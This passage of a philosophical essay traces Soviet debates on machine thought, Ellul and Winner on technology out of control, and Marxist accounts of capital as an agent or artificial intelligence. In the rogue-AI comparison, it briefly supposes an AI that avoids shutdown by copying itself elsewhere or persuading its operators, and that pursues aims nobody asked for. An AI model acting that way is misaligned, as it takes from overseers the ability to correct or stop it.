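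In the 1970s Ilyenkov thought he had found proof in a school for deaf-blind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow. A teacher would hold a child's hand around a spoon and guide it to the mouth, repeatedly, until the child took over the movement. The children learned to speak through their hands later, and several went on to Moscow University. When somebody asked one of them, Alexander Suvorov, how a mind could develop without sight and hearing, he answered that he saw and heard with the eyes and ears of all his friends and of all humankind.

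The school's results, which others disputed, support only part of the theory. They suggest that a person needs other people to develop a mind. They do not show that the brain is secondary, because every pupil had one, and nobody has used the school's methods to teach something without a brain to speak.

Ilyenkov applied the theory to computers in a 1966 essay, *Machine and Human*, with Aleksandr Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov. They accused Western engineers of misstating the problem of "man and machine", which they saw as really a problem of "the relationship between man and man" through the things people have made, including the machinery of production. When a machine seems to rival or command people, they argued, one should therefore ask which people are using it to deal with which others. According to Chukhrov's *The philosophical disability of reason* (2020), they also said that to build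 an artificial mind, engineers would have to create a whole civilization of machines, independent of the human one, because thought depends on a body, on practical activity and on people of every generation and place.

Another of Ilyenkov's objections to computers was that thought advances by working through contradictions, whereas a program must either solve a contradiction or get rid of it. He made fun of getting rid of contradictions in *The Mystery of the Black Box*, a story that a university newspaper in Rostov printed in March 1964 and that opens his book *On Idols and Ideals* (1968). A cyberneticist named Adam Adamich decides that human brains are too slow and builds a machine that thinks faster. In a thousandth of a second, it models the history of a civilization of machines. These machines hold congresses and laugh at an old legend that a being called "man" created them. Each has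 perfected a single ability. A thinking ear can already hear everything on the planet, and there is no sound in space, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still orders it to improve. To remove such contradictions, the machines set up a Black Box, which they worship. It stays silent when they give it incompatible instructions, and it turns out to be empty. The machines punish Adam for thinking too much by replacing his head with a memory device.

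Kobylin (2025), in *The Annoying Companion of the Cosmic Sovereign*, reads these machines as human abilities separated from one another, each developing in isolation until it reaches a dead end. On this reading, which fits the 1966 essay, the story is about the division of labor, which makes a person all ear or all hands, and about people who would like a system to settle their conflicts for them. Ilyenkov did not oppose computers. According to Timashov (2023), in *Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on humanism and technocracy*, Ilyenkov saw technology as a means to goals that a society sets itself as an ideal. He feared that the engineers and physicists then taking over Soviet philosophy would treat the choice of those goals as a calculation.

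### Pushkin and Ursul's case for cybernetics

Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul tried to show in *Informatics, Cybernetics, Intellect* that Marxists had no reason to deny that algorithms could think. Chukhrov dates the book to 1979 in the main text and to 1989 in the notes. Ilyenkov died in March 1979, so he probably never read it. Chukhrov uses Ilyenkov's own writings to assemble his side of the dispute.

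Pushkin and Ursul point out that cybernetic systems regulate themselves, as the circulation of the blood does, and that some also learn. They argue that if dialectics is the theory of development, a program that reproduces such development is dialectical. Ilyenkov answers that dialectics requires a relation to something outside the system, through which the system changes. A circulation that only maintains itself has no such relation. This is a reasonable reply about blood, but it does not rule out that a machine could be dialectical if it changed through its dealings with people and things.

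Next they argue from Marxism's own account of consciousness. If material processes and the social environment produce consciousness, and an individual is part of a social system, then a model of that system could include consciousness as one of its products. Ilyenkov would object that this still treats consciousness as something the brain evolved and society merely extended, when it was general and external from the start. But his objection may help his opponents more than him, because a mind that exists in tools, language and shared practices is at least partly available to anything that can take part in them, whereas engineers might be unable to reproduce one that existed only inside a brain.

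The last argument concerns a distinction in German philosophy between reason and the understanding, which merely calculates by fixed rules. Soviet philosophers granted computers understanding but reserved reason for people. Pushkin and Ursul replied that reason continually turns into rules. Somebody once had to discover every routine method of calculation, so to deny that calculation is thought is to separate thought from its own results. Ilyenkov accepted that thought produces rules, but argued that following a procedure need not produce a new insight, even though the procedure came from one.

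### The Pospelovs and the computer as a tool

By then, the people who ran Soviet research on AI saw the computer as a tool for people to think with. The mathematicians and engineers mostly agreed with the philosophers about this, although they disagreed about whether science could model thought at all. Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general, led the Academy's AI bodies from 1973. In 1986, while asking fellow academicians for a council on artificial intelligence, he told them that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would. They established the council in 1987. He had argued in 1985 that a computer holds human knowledge in material form but has no intellect of its own, so a chess tournament between computers is really a tournament between their programmers.

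This is a Soviet version of the instrument view, and chess is an awkward example for it because programmers often lose to their own programs. The knowledge they put into the machine is mostly about how to search for moves, and the machine finds the moves.

As tools, computers had an obvious use in Soviet economic planning. In 1959 Kitov proposed a national computer network to run the economy, but he criticized the Defense Ministry in the same letter and lost his party membership and his post. Later schemes on that scale also failed, but the goal of rational management continued to guide the AI program. The program's main theorist was the mathematician Dmitry Pospelov, who was not related to Germogen. He and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin criticized the General Problem Solver, an American program that treated thinking as choosing among given paths at each step through a maze. They argued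 in 1972 that the paths in real problems are not given in advance, so a machine would have to store a model of its surroundings and build the maze itself.

Dmitry Pospelov developed this into "situational management" of large systems, such as a seaport or a city. No one can write down the exact purpose of a city, so no one can optimize it, and some of its parts have free will. He therefore gave up trying to describe such systems completely in formulas. His models used the approximate terms people reason in, such as distances from "very far" to "very close", and he borrowed standard characters and plots from the study of fairy tales. He also took up the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin's idea that many simple automata can coordinate through local interactions without a central controller. In 1984 he co-wrote a popular book called *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, a politically sensitive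 title in a centrally planned economy.

Members of the Academy's AI program used this conception to decide what counted as AI. They excluded the champion chess program Kaissa because it searched through combinations instead of imitating human players. They preferred the project of Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion who spent decades trying to program the way a master thinks but never produced a competitive player. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, whose statistical theory of learning later became famous, worked outside the AI bodies. A defense of the tool view that assumes people write a machine's methods into it fits Dmitry Pospelov's systems much better than it fits machines that learn from data. The tool view has outlived the Soviet Union. *The Problem of the Essence of Computer Technology* (Koryakin, 2025) still calls computers a universal means of human self-development.

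### Do machines only recombine?

The claim that computers can only reproduce existing patterns was a prediction about their output. Mathematics is a good place to test it because the errors in a false proof are usually easy to see. Two results from 2026 are evidence against it.

The mathematician Terence Tao analyzed a result from work with the AI model Fable in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). The result shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians had suspected since 1939 that if a polynomial map multiplies small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere (apart from sign), then another polynomial map can undo it. Tao noted that the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A machine that only shuffled known pieces at random would therefore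 probably have missed it.

The other result bears more directly on new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If it is true, it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from those in which almost none can. Aaronson also reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. If she is right, the proof also counts against Ilyenkov's denial that formal procedures lead back to insight, unless "insight" applies only to people.

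Every human proof, including Kolmogorov's, combines old axioms and symbols, so the objection that the new proof does the same doesn't distinguish the machine from a mathematician. Andryushchenko's point about the bee is stronger, because a new result does not show that the machine reached it as a mathematician would, or that it understood anything. But this point concerns the process, and relying on it means giving up the prediction about the product. Neither result shows that a machine had a goal of its own, since the machines worked on conjectures that people already wanted settled.

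### Would a language model meet Ilyenkov's condition?

By the strict standard of 1966, no existing machine thinks, because machines have no civilization of their own, but no child meets that standard either. Suvorov joined an existing civilization, and Ilyenkov took this as the model of how a mind forms. If joining one is enough for a child, the demand that machines build their own from nothing needs a separate justification. That justification can't be that only human bodies think, because in *On Idols and Ideals* Ilyenkov allowed that thinking beings on other planets might resemble an octopus or a mold spread over stones.

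A more reasonable condition would be that a thinking thing must form its abilities in social activity and then take part in that activity. A language model meets the first half because it learns from an enormous record of what people have written to one another. Its abilities come from social activity more obviously than those of any earlier machine. The semiotician Yury Lotman proposed in 1977 that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from the collective consciousness of culture rather than the individual mind. But Ilyenkov would have pointed out that a record of activity is not the activity. The children at Zagorsk learned what a spoon is by eating with someone. A model that has only read about spoons lacks that practice, which is probably the best reason to say it fails the condition.

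The objection is weaker when a model acts. A model that writes a program, runs it and tries another approach when it fails is working on an object that resists its efforts and that people made and use. This is a narrow kind of practice, because it involves no physical objects such as spoons, and the model often works with automated tests rather than people.

Ivashchuk (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Eternal Problem of Philosophy*, cites "model autophagy disorder" as evidence that AI remains secondary to human thought. Models develop this disorder when each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones without enough fresh human material. The decline does show that such models depend on people. By Ilyenkov's account, though, human beings depend on other people just as deeply, and a child at Zagorsk whom nobody taught would not have learned to speak. Dependence on people therefore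 can't by itself rule out a machine as a thinker, since it would also rule out Suvorov.

Ilyenkov's remaining defense is that people take part in social activity, while a machine, like a spoon, only serves it. That may be true of a given machine, but one cannot tell from its origin, because the pupil and the model both got their abilities from others. One would have to see how the machine behaves when it works with people, and especially whether it ever pursues something that none of them asked for. It could do so without thinking in Ilyenkov's sense, as his thinking ear does when it keeps trying to improve even though there is nothing left for it to hear.

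## Ellul and Winner on technology out of control, 1954–1980

Soviet philosophers argued over whether a machine could ever have aims. Jacques Ellul, a historian of law at the University of Bordeaux, argued in a 1954 French book that people had lost control of their technology even though no machine had aims of its own. The book appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, and the American political theorist Langdon Winner reworked its argument in the 1970s. Both men knew Marx's work well and doubted that changing who owned the machines would restore control.

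### What Ellul means by technique

Ellul's subject is *la technique*, which includes much more than machinery. A technique is any regular method of getting a result, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, quotes Ellul's definition of modern technique as the totality of rationally developed methods that are the most efficient available, in every field of activity. This includes propaganda, vocational guidance and an office's system of punched cards as well as the steam engine. Earlier societies used techniques in only a few areas and often cared more about something else. For example, when a New England family invited the neighbors to a "bee" to get a job done, the work was mostly a pretext for meeting.

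Ellul argues that once people judge methods by efficiency alone, they stop choosing between them. An engineer who has measured two processes cannot decide which is more efficient, just as nobody can decide whether four is greater than three. Ellul calls this automatism. But it works only where people already agree on what to measure. If one process is faster and the other is cleaner, someone still has to decide how to weigh speed against cleanliness.

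Ellul also holds that techniques multiply without anybody planning it, because each one creates problems that only another can solve. His example is the garbage-disposal unit, which saves housework by washing kitchen waste down the sink but pollutes the rivers. Bacteria need a great deal of oxygen to break the waste down, so engineers must find a way to put oxygen into rivers. Techniques also combine, and Ellul thinks this makes them grow in geometric progression. If any number of them can combine, each new technique doubles the number of possible combinations, from 1,024 with ten techniques to 2,048 with eleven. But most of those combinations would be useless, so the doubling doesn't show how fast useful techniques grow.

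The same process ties techniques together. More productive machines required new methods of selling. Workers and buyers moved to cities, which then needed town planning as well as mass amusements to make life there bearable. Ellul concludes that a society can't keep the techniques it likes and discard the rest. He argues that nuclear research had to produce the bomb before it could produce industrial power. The example is doubtful because physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942, before anyone had a bomb, although they built it as part of the bomb project.

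Ellul calls technique autonomous, meaning that markets, governments and moral codes adapt to it and no longer direct it. In his view, a moral objection has no effect on a technical decision until somebody restates it as a technical problem.

Ellul often writes as though technique were a being that acts and tolerates no judgment. Heystee warns against reading this literally, because technique exists only in what people and their machines do. Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, also insists that the autonomy Ellul attributes to technique is not a will, and compares it to a moving train that is difficult to stop or steer. Azaïs quotes Ellul's later book *The Technological System* (1977), where Ellul tells readers not to look for the independent motion of technology in an "uprising of the robots".

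### Technique in the place of capital

Ellul learned from Marx to look behind a society's professed ideals for the material conditions that shape it. He thought Marx's followers had misidentified those conditions. Azaïs quotes him as saying, "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did." In his reading, Marx treated production as the revolutionary part of the economy and distribution as the conservative part, and technical invention revolutionizes production. Ellul therefore calls it self-deception to put economics at the base of Marx's system when everything in it depends on technique.

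Classes do appear in Ellul's history. He writes that technical progress "is a function of bourgeois money", and gives the example of James Watt, who had finished his steam engine but was ruined until the manufacturer Matthew Boulton saw a profit in it. But he thinks the French state recognized the power of technique before the bourgeoisie did, during the Revolution and under Napoleon. The workers were the last to accept technique, and some were still demanding the suppression of machinery in 1848. Marx then taught them to blame their masters for their misery and to expect liberation from technical progress. Rising comfort seemed to prove him right, and after that, in Ellul's account, every class wanted more technique. Marx had distinguished the machine from capital's use of it in order to attack the employers, but the distinction thus removed the last serious resistance to the machine.

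This explains why Ellul stopped treating capital as the cause, but it doesn't prove that he was right to. A Marxist can answer that manufacturers look for the most efficient method because competitors will ruin them if they don't, so the pressure Ellul describes comes from capital. To separate the two explanations, Ellul needed a society that had got rid of private capitalists and still pursued efficiency in the same way.

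### Drift and the technological imperative

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) tried to state the theory without Ellul's fatalistic tone. He had studied at Berkeley during the student revolt of 1964, when a speaker urged the crowd to put their bodies on the gears of the machine until it stopped. In the book, he asks what governs a technological society as well as who governs it.

One of his best cases comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the far north of Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the district of Sevettijärvi for fishing trips. In the 1960s the herders replaced their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles. They could then carry out the yearly roundup in a single operation, so they stopped staying close to the animals through the winter, and the tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly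 because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families sold animals to pay for buying and running a snowmobile, until they had to leave herding. The community had been highly egalitarian, but it soon became unequal and had unemployed people for the first time.

Every herder who bought a snowmobile knew what it was for, but nobody chose the other changes it brought. Winner calls this kind of change technological drift. He adds that such consequences are unintended but also "not *not* intended", because hardly anyone who introduces a new machine plans to prevent them. People expect an invention to do more than its inventor had in mind, and they usually welcome this as progress.

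The herders also faced what Winner calls the technological imperative, meaning that a technology works only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit it. Once the reindeer had gone wild, the herders could gather them only through an organized drive with snowmobiles. They now needed fuel, repairs and cash, which they had managed without before. Winner insists that the imperative involves no occult force, only the fact that anyone who wants a result and has chosen a means must also supply whatever that means requires. They may not learn what it requires until much later.

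### Reverse adaptation

Winner's most original idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. For example, American colleges used a standardized test that a computer could score to find out how well school-leavers were educated. It could measure only what students could show by filling in squares with a pencil in four hours. Students began to spend much of their last school years practicing for it, and teachers had less reason to teach writing, which it didn't measure. An official of the testing organization reported that teachers were saying schools would not value writing if the test left it out.

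Large organizations do this on a larger scale. After the moon landings, NASA had an enormous staff and no mission large enough to occupy it. It proposed a space shuttle, flights to other planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner finds the same argument behind every proposal, that the country must not let such a team break up. He also describes how a large enterprise may buy up its suppliers to avoid depending on the market, win over the officials who regulate it, or advertise until the public wants what it can make. Power companies, for example, spent millions promoting electrical luxuries while warning of an energy crisis.

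Winner often writes that "the system" decides such things, though he explains that a system consists of people and equipment together, and that the people think and act throughout. The people in his examples are fairly easy to name. NASA's engineers wanted to keep their jobs, the aerospace firms wanted contracts, and Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston wanted the firms. The argument for calling this a loss of control is that none of them had to decide that a shuttle was the best use of the money. Winner himself denies that no one is at the wheel, and says only that the relation between driver and car has become problematic.

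### The essay of 1980 and its bridges

Winner's best-known piece is the essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in the *Modern Technology* issue of the journal *Daedalus* (1980). It opens with the overpasses that the New York official Robert Moses built above the parkways of Long Island. Following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built too low for buses, so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, could not easily reach his park at Jones Beach.

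The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999, objecting that the law already kept buses and trucks off parkways of this kind and that people without cars could get to the beach by other roads. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella found that the bridges on one of Moses's Long Island parkways were lower than those on similar roads nearby. His finding supports part of the story, but the evidence for the motive still comes mainly from one of Moses's aides.

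Even if Caro was right, the bridges are an odd example of technology out of control, because they did exactly what a bigoted official wanted. The essay's mechanical tomato harvester suits Winner's larger theory better. Researchers at the University of California developed it with growers in mind, and because it was economical only on large farms, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in little more than a decade. Winner denies that anyone plotted this.

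### Compared with a rogue AI

Heystee distinguishes the danger of technology that is out of control from that of technology that is "rogue." In Heystee's usage, technology is out of control when it works against human purposes and there is no obvious way to subordinate it to them again. "Rogue" suggests an antagonist that openly frustrates people. A technological society doesn't openly frustrate its members, because it shapes their wants to match what it can efficiently supply.

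The actors in Ellul's and Winner's cases are all human, whereas a rogue AI would itself be an actor. The herder, the test official and the NASA engineer each do something sensible, and the harm comes from the combined effect of such actions.

The society Ellul describes pursues efficiency, and the organizations Winner describes pursue their own upkeep and growth. These are standards or interests that people have absorbed, whereas a rogue AI might pursue something that no person wants.

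Heystee points out that technique cannot be switched off, because it is spread through the whole of society. A rogue AI, by contrast, would run on particular computers, and in principle somebody could cut the power, unless the system had copied itself elsewhere or persuaded its operators not to. Winner gives another reason they might hesitate. A society that has organized its work around electricity must keep the power stations running, whatever it thinks of them, and the same could become true of an AI system on which hospitals or banks depended.

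Drift persists because people cannot or do not act together, and it would end if they did, whereas a rogue AI might carry on even if everyone agreed to stop it. If everyone in Sevettijärvi agreed to give up snowmobiles, they would have a few hard winters with half-wild reindeer, but the machines would stay in their sheds.

### The Marxist objection

Marxists object to this account, and Winner states their objection fairly. They say that what he calls an imperative of technology is the work of a ruling class, which adjusts policy to suit itself so skillfully that the result looks like a technical necessity. In their view, a theorist who blames "technology" helps that class hide its role. NASA's contractors are a good example of what they mean, as are the oil and railroad companies that Winner often discusses.

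He answers with the example of the Soviet Union. Lenin wanted workers to run industry and the state, and he expected the division of labor to disappear under communism. But he also wanted electrification and Taylorism, the American system of timing and prescribing a worker's every motion. In a single sentence, he called Taylorism a refined form of brutality and a great scientific achievement. In *State and Revolution*, written on the eve of the October Revolution, he predicted that armed workers could take control of production within twenty-four hours. He cited Friedrich Engels, who had said that no factory, railway or ship could run without some subordination. Lenin expected the engineers to obey the workers just as they had obeyed the capitalists.

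Half a century later, Winner judged the Soviet Union a remarkable success in growth, output and military strength, but a miserable failure in abolishing classes and giving workers control. He argued that the change in ownership had made so little difference to working life because the revolution took over machinery and methods that required hierarchy, and a regime fighting for survival had no wish to tamper with them. Ellul had been even more dismissive. In his closing chapter, he treated the Communist belief that technical development leads to freedom as one more sign that people do not understand technique.

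The Soviet case is strong evidence against the claim that private ownership is the whole problem, but weaker evidence that technology is. Soviet managers were copying methods that capitalists had designed, under military pressure from capitalist states, and they answered to a party elite with interests of its own. A Marxist may reasonably call that elite a new class of owners. Winner concedes much of this when he says it would be absurd to explain Soviet history by technology alone, and he offers his theory as a supplement to class analysis. The Soviet case supports the limited conclusion that a change of owners should be expected to leave many of the same problems in place if the machines and targets stay the same.

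### Ellul's readers on AI

Heystee uses Ellul to criticize organizations such as the Center for AI Safety and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals hostile to them. Heystee argues that they place the loss of control in the future although it has already happened, look for it in an identifiable machine, and assume that people can still redirect the development of AI. In Heystee's account, image recognition and language processing arose because earlier techniques had produced masses of data that had to be handled, and curiosity and financial incentives mattered little.

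That last claim is hard to believe of an industry that raises as much money as AI companies do, and Azaïs, who is equally a follower of Ellul, treats those companies' wealth and influence as close to central. Heystee is more convincing in conceding that the warnings about rogue AI may be reasonable in their own terms. A society that has drifted for two centuries can still build a dangerous machine and, if anything, is more likely to, since by Ellul's reasoning nobody would be in a position to stop.

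Azaïs starts from the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development, and treats the intelligent machine that turns on humanity as a myth. In this account, "AI" is a jumble of applications, from satellite navigation to the detection of skin cancer, and the myth makes them look like a single thing that is becoming a mind. Azaïs argues that people have already let a technical system decide for them, and that the myth moves this into a science-fiction future where they can do nothing about it. Meanwhile, the ordinary uses of AI lead people to think of their own intelligence as calculation and to behave accordingly, which Azaïs considers a greater danger than machines becoming like people.

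This is a plausible account of why the story appeals to people, and it is close to the fetishism charge, with technique in place of capital. But it does little to show whether the story is false. Azaïs maintains that it hardly matters whether the fear of AI is sincere or self-interested, and never examines how any AI system behaves. People told stories about flying long before they flew, so a myth about something does not prevent it from happening.

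Azaïs also finds a contradiction in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. According to the essay, developers make a system increasingly autonomous, which enables it to escape their control, and then impose rules to prevent that. The tension is real, but an employer faces the same one when hiring a manager, who must be left to act alone to be useful but is dangerous if untrustworthy. People live with that arrangement, though it sometimes goes badly. Whether they can do so with an AI depends on how the system behaves, which the essay does not discuss.

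### How far the precedent goes

Ellul was a Protestant with anarchist sympathies who distrusted every government, and Winner came out of the Berkeley left. They give people on the left a respectable precedent for arguing, without ignoring power, that technology can escape its owners' control. If Winner is right about reverse adaptation, the owners of a technology may end up pursuing what it can do instead of what they first wanted. The instrument view, that an AI only carries out its owners' purposes, would then be too simple.

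The precedent does not include a machine with a goal of its own. Ellul did consider machines with purposes, and in his last chapter he quotes Pierre de Latil, a French writer on cybernetics, on devices such as the automatic pilot, which corrects its own errors without anyone noticing them. Latil remarks that purpose, which people had sometimes attributed to an intelligence innate in living things, is here "artificially built into the machine". Ellul classifies these devices as techniques of the second degree, meant to help people master those of the first, and moves on. He doesn't seem to have considered that a machine might come to have a purpose that nobody had built in.

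## Capital itself described as a system with a will, 1867–2024

Marxists answer Ellul that the pressure for efficiency comes from capital, the whole process of investing money to get more of it. This answer leads to an idea beyond anything Marx wrote about machines, that capital has an aim regardless of what the people involved in it want. Later writers compared capital to a runaway machine and even to an artificial intelligence. The comparison matters because many people who deny that an AI can have goals readily say that capital has them.

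### Money that has to grow

In chapter 4 of *Capital*, Marx compares two kinds of exchange. A farmer sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity), and it ends when somebody wears the clothes. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. This is M–C–M′, where

M′ = M + ΔM

and ΔM is the extra £10. Since the merchant begins and ends with money, the exchange has a point only if the amount grows. It also has no natural end, because £110 is a limited sum just as £100 was, and there is the same reason to increase it. A manufacturer's money goes through the same circuit, except that C then consists of materials, machines and people's capacity to work, and the increase comes from surplus labor.

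Marx writes that the owner of money acts as a capitalist only so far as increasing it is his sole motive. The capitalist is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The consciousness belongs to a person, but his aim comes from the circulation of capital. Soon afterward, however, Marx calls value itself the active factor, which keeps changing from money into goods and back as it grows. His German phrase for it was *automatisches Subjekt*. The Victorian translation has only "an automatically active character", but *Mind Control Without Controller* (Degen, 2025) uses a 2024 translation that has "automatic subject".

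Marx is joking when he writes that value lays golden eggs. In his theory money never grows by itself, and anyone who thinks a loan does has overlooked the workers whose labor pays the interest. But owners really are under pressure to keep enlarging their capital, and later writers compared this pressure to a will.

### Two mills

Suppose two cloth mills each start with a capital of £1,000. A yard costs £1 to make and sells for £1.10, and each mill turns over its capital once a year, so each earns 10 percent. The first owner spends a tenth of the profit and reinvests the rest. The second likes good dinners, spends four-fifths and reinvests a fifth. After nine years the first mill has

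£1,000 × 1.09⁹ ≈ £2,172

and the second has

£1,000 × 1.02⁹ ≈ £1,195.

Engineers now develop a better mill, which costs £2,000 to set up and makes cloth for 80p a yard. Only the first owner can afford it. This owner cuts the price to 90p and still makes 10p on each yard, while the second owner loses 10p. Even if the second owner gives up the dinners, the second mill loses a tenth of its capital every year and has less than half left after seven years.

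The winner then retires and leaves the business to a daughter who would rather spend the profits than reinvest them. Eventually a third mill whose owner reinvests more will outcompete hers, as her parent outcompeted the second owner, unless she foresees this and reinvests too. Owners want different things, but the mills that survive are the ones whose owners act as though growth were their aim.

Degen quotes Marx's remark that competition turns the laws of capitalist production into external laws that individual capitalists must obey, and adds that an entrepreneur may sincerely believe the product is useful. Marx elsewhere called this pressure the "mute compulsion of economic relations". Mau (2021) argues in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* that it is a distinct form of power that neither violence nor ideology can explain. In the example, nobody threatens the second owner or has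 to persuade the daughter that yachts are wrong.

The example leaves out bank loans and monopolies, among other things. An owner able to borrow £805 could have bought the better mill, and a firm with a monopoly can go decades without making much effort to improve. The pressure to grow is therefore a tendency, stronger in some trades than in others.

### Camatte and Postone

The French Marxist Jacques Camatte thought capital had gone beyond anyone's control, writing in *The Wandering of Humanity* (1973) that it "has run away (as the cyberneticians put it)". In cybernetics, a runaway is a process whose results drive it further, like the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. M–C–M′ has this form because the profit from each round enlarges the investment in the next.

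In a companion essay, *Against Domestication* (1973), Camatte pointed to the monetary crisis, pollution and the exhaustion of natural resources, and wrote that the people best placed to influence the economy now realized they were powerless. Marx had assumed capital would always depend on wage labor and gold, but Camatte believed it had escaped these limits by turning people, including workers, into "capitalist beings". He therefore stopped expecting the working class to make the revolution and looked to humanity as a whole.

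Camatte still did not think that capital could do without people. Even in the most mechanical future he imagined, an automated system with human beings as accessories, people kept an executive role. His evidence also falls short of his conclusion that capital is in charge. Governments in 1973 were failing to control several things, but this may have been because they disagreed or did not try very hard. He counted measures against pollution as capital adapting itself to nature, so both pollution and efforts to reduce it would support his conclusion.

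The historian Moishe Postone gave a more careful account in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He argued that value and capital are themselves the basic social relations of capitalism, and that these impersonal forms dominate owners as well as workers. Many Marxists instead treat them as a screen for one class's rule over another. Postone compared the result of this domination to a treadmill. A mill that doubles its output per hour gains an advantage only until its rivals do the same. After that, an hour of weaving creates no more value than before, and everyone has to work at the new standard to keep up, although nobody ordered it.

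Hegel described history as the work of a Subject, a spirit that moves itself and comes to know itself. Postone read Marx as giving this role to capital, though capital knows nothing. For Postone, capital's "will" is a direction that results from how people depend on one another's labor, and he did not suppose that there was a mind behind it.

### Land's identity of capitalism and AI

In the 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", quoted by the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, the British philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Land became the best-known theorist of accelerationism, which holds that people should speed up capitalism's technological upheaval instead of resisting it. *On Nick Land* (Wark, 2017) describes capital as the only agent in Land's version.

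Land (2014) told a conference that the thesis of his talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, had guided all his interests for twenty years. The thesis is, roughly, that capitalism and AI are the same thing because they are heading for the same end. Land argued that people who study intelligent machines and people who defend free markets keep arriving at the same ideas, especially that of order without a planner. For example, researchers had joined simple robot parts together and got complex behavior that nobody had designed. He asked whether anyone could usefully keep the two subjects apart.

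This is weak evidence that they are one thing, because a traffic jam also forms without a planner, and it isn't heading for any end. Land would need to show what end an intelligent machine has, and he doesn't attempt this in the talk. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a critical article, finds contradictions in Land's concept of capital that give reason to doubt whether capital has become independent of human subjectivity at all.

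Some accelerationists on the left wanted to keep the technology and get rid of capitalism, a position that resembles Marx's distinction between a machine and capital's use of it. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land calls their distinction "wholly artificial". If AI and capital share one end, no AI could have a goal that conflicts with capital's, so Land ends up close to the instrument view, though he celebrates what its Marxist supporters deplore. His earlier writing sometimes suggests otherwise. Wark quotes a passage in which AI arrives as an alien that people hold as property and keep in chains, and notes that Land never pursued the question of property. Such an alien would be somebody's capital and would also have its own reasons to escape.

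### Wright's control system

The economist Ian Wright argues in a 2020 essay that capital is literally a control system in the scientific sense, a claim that is easier to check. A thermostat is a simple example of such a system, and Wright finds the same kind of feedback loop in any large private fortune. The target is the highest average return, and the profit rates of the fortune's investments are the sensor readings. The owner or a hired expert compares these rates and moves the money.

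Suppose a fortune of £1 million is divided equally between a bakery chain that returns 4 percent and a software firm that returns 8 percent. The average return is 6 percent. Moving £250,000 from the bakeries to the software firm raises it to 7 percent, if the two rates stay the same. Nothing in this loop measures the quality of the bread or what happens to the bakers. People compare the returns, but Wright calls them replaceable components, because a fortune can outlive its owner and an expert whose returns are poor will probably lose the job.

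Wright also calls capital a "real god". The Weekly Worker, a British socialist newspaper, places this in a long Marxist tradition and treats it as a metaphor that captures something true. Describing capital as a control system is less of a metaphor. A fortune run this way fits the minimal definition of an agent fairly well, because if a new law closes off one investment, the money goes into another.

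This is harder to say of capital as a whole. In *Inhuman Intelligence*, a review for the Cleveland Review of Books, Jordan Ecker discusses Beverley Best's *The Automatic Fetish* (2024), a study of the third volume of *Capital*. Ecker takes Best's argument to imply that a "misaligned artificial intelligence" already animates the world. But one of the review's main examples counts against this. In Marx's theory only living labor creates surplus value, yet each firm tries to raise its own profit by replacing workers with machines. If they all succeed, they shrink the source of everyone's profit. Each firm pursues profit, but capital as a whole does not behave as if it did. Wright avoids this difficulty by describing many separate, competing controllers.

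### A formal model

Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put such ideas into mathematics. They define capital as a "historical agential system" that arises within society and consists of quantified value together with whatever pursues its maximization. It is historical because what can happen next depends on the sequence of past events. "Agential" comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent is any rule λ that takes the history *h* so far and gives a probability to each possible action *a*:

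λ(*a* | *h*).

A second rule, the environment, gives the probability of what the agent observes next.

Ten propositions complete the model. Capital comes in discrete units, like cents, and each unit allows its holder to observe certain things and take certain actions. Some actions generate new units. Holders can also pool their units and act with all of them together. A person, company, state or computer program in control of a pool is an agent of capital, and its goal is to make the sum

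Σ γ*ᵗ* *rₜ*

as large as possible. Here *rₜ* is the gain at time *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later gains count. If γ is 0.9 a year, £150 in five years counts as about £89 today, so the agent would rather have £100 now. If γ is 0.95, it counts as £116 and the agent waits. Carissimo and Korecki add that an agent may never find the best course, because new possibilities keep appearing and some old ones disappear for good.

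They then distinguish quantitative ways of choosing an action, which they equate with optimization, from qualitative ways, such as following an ethical conviction. Capital counts as artificially intelligent to the extent that its agents choose quantitatively. Their main example is the algorithm that recommends videos or posts. It uses data about users to choose recommendations that hold their attention, and the platform sells that attention to advertisers.

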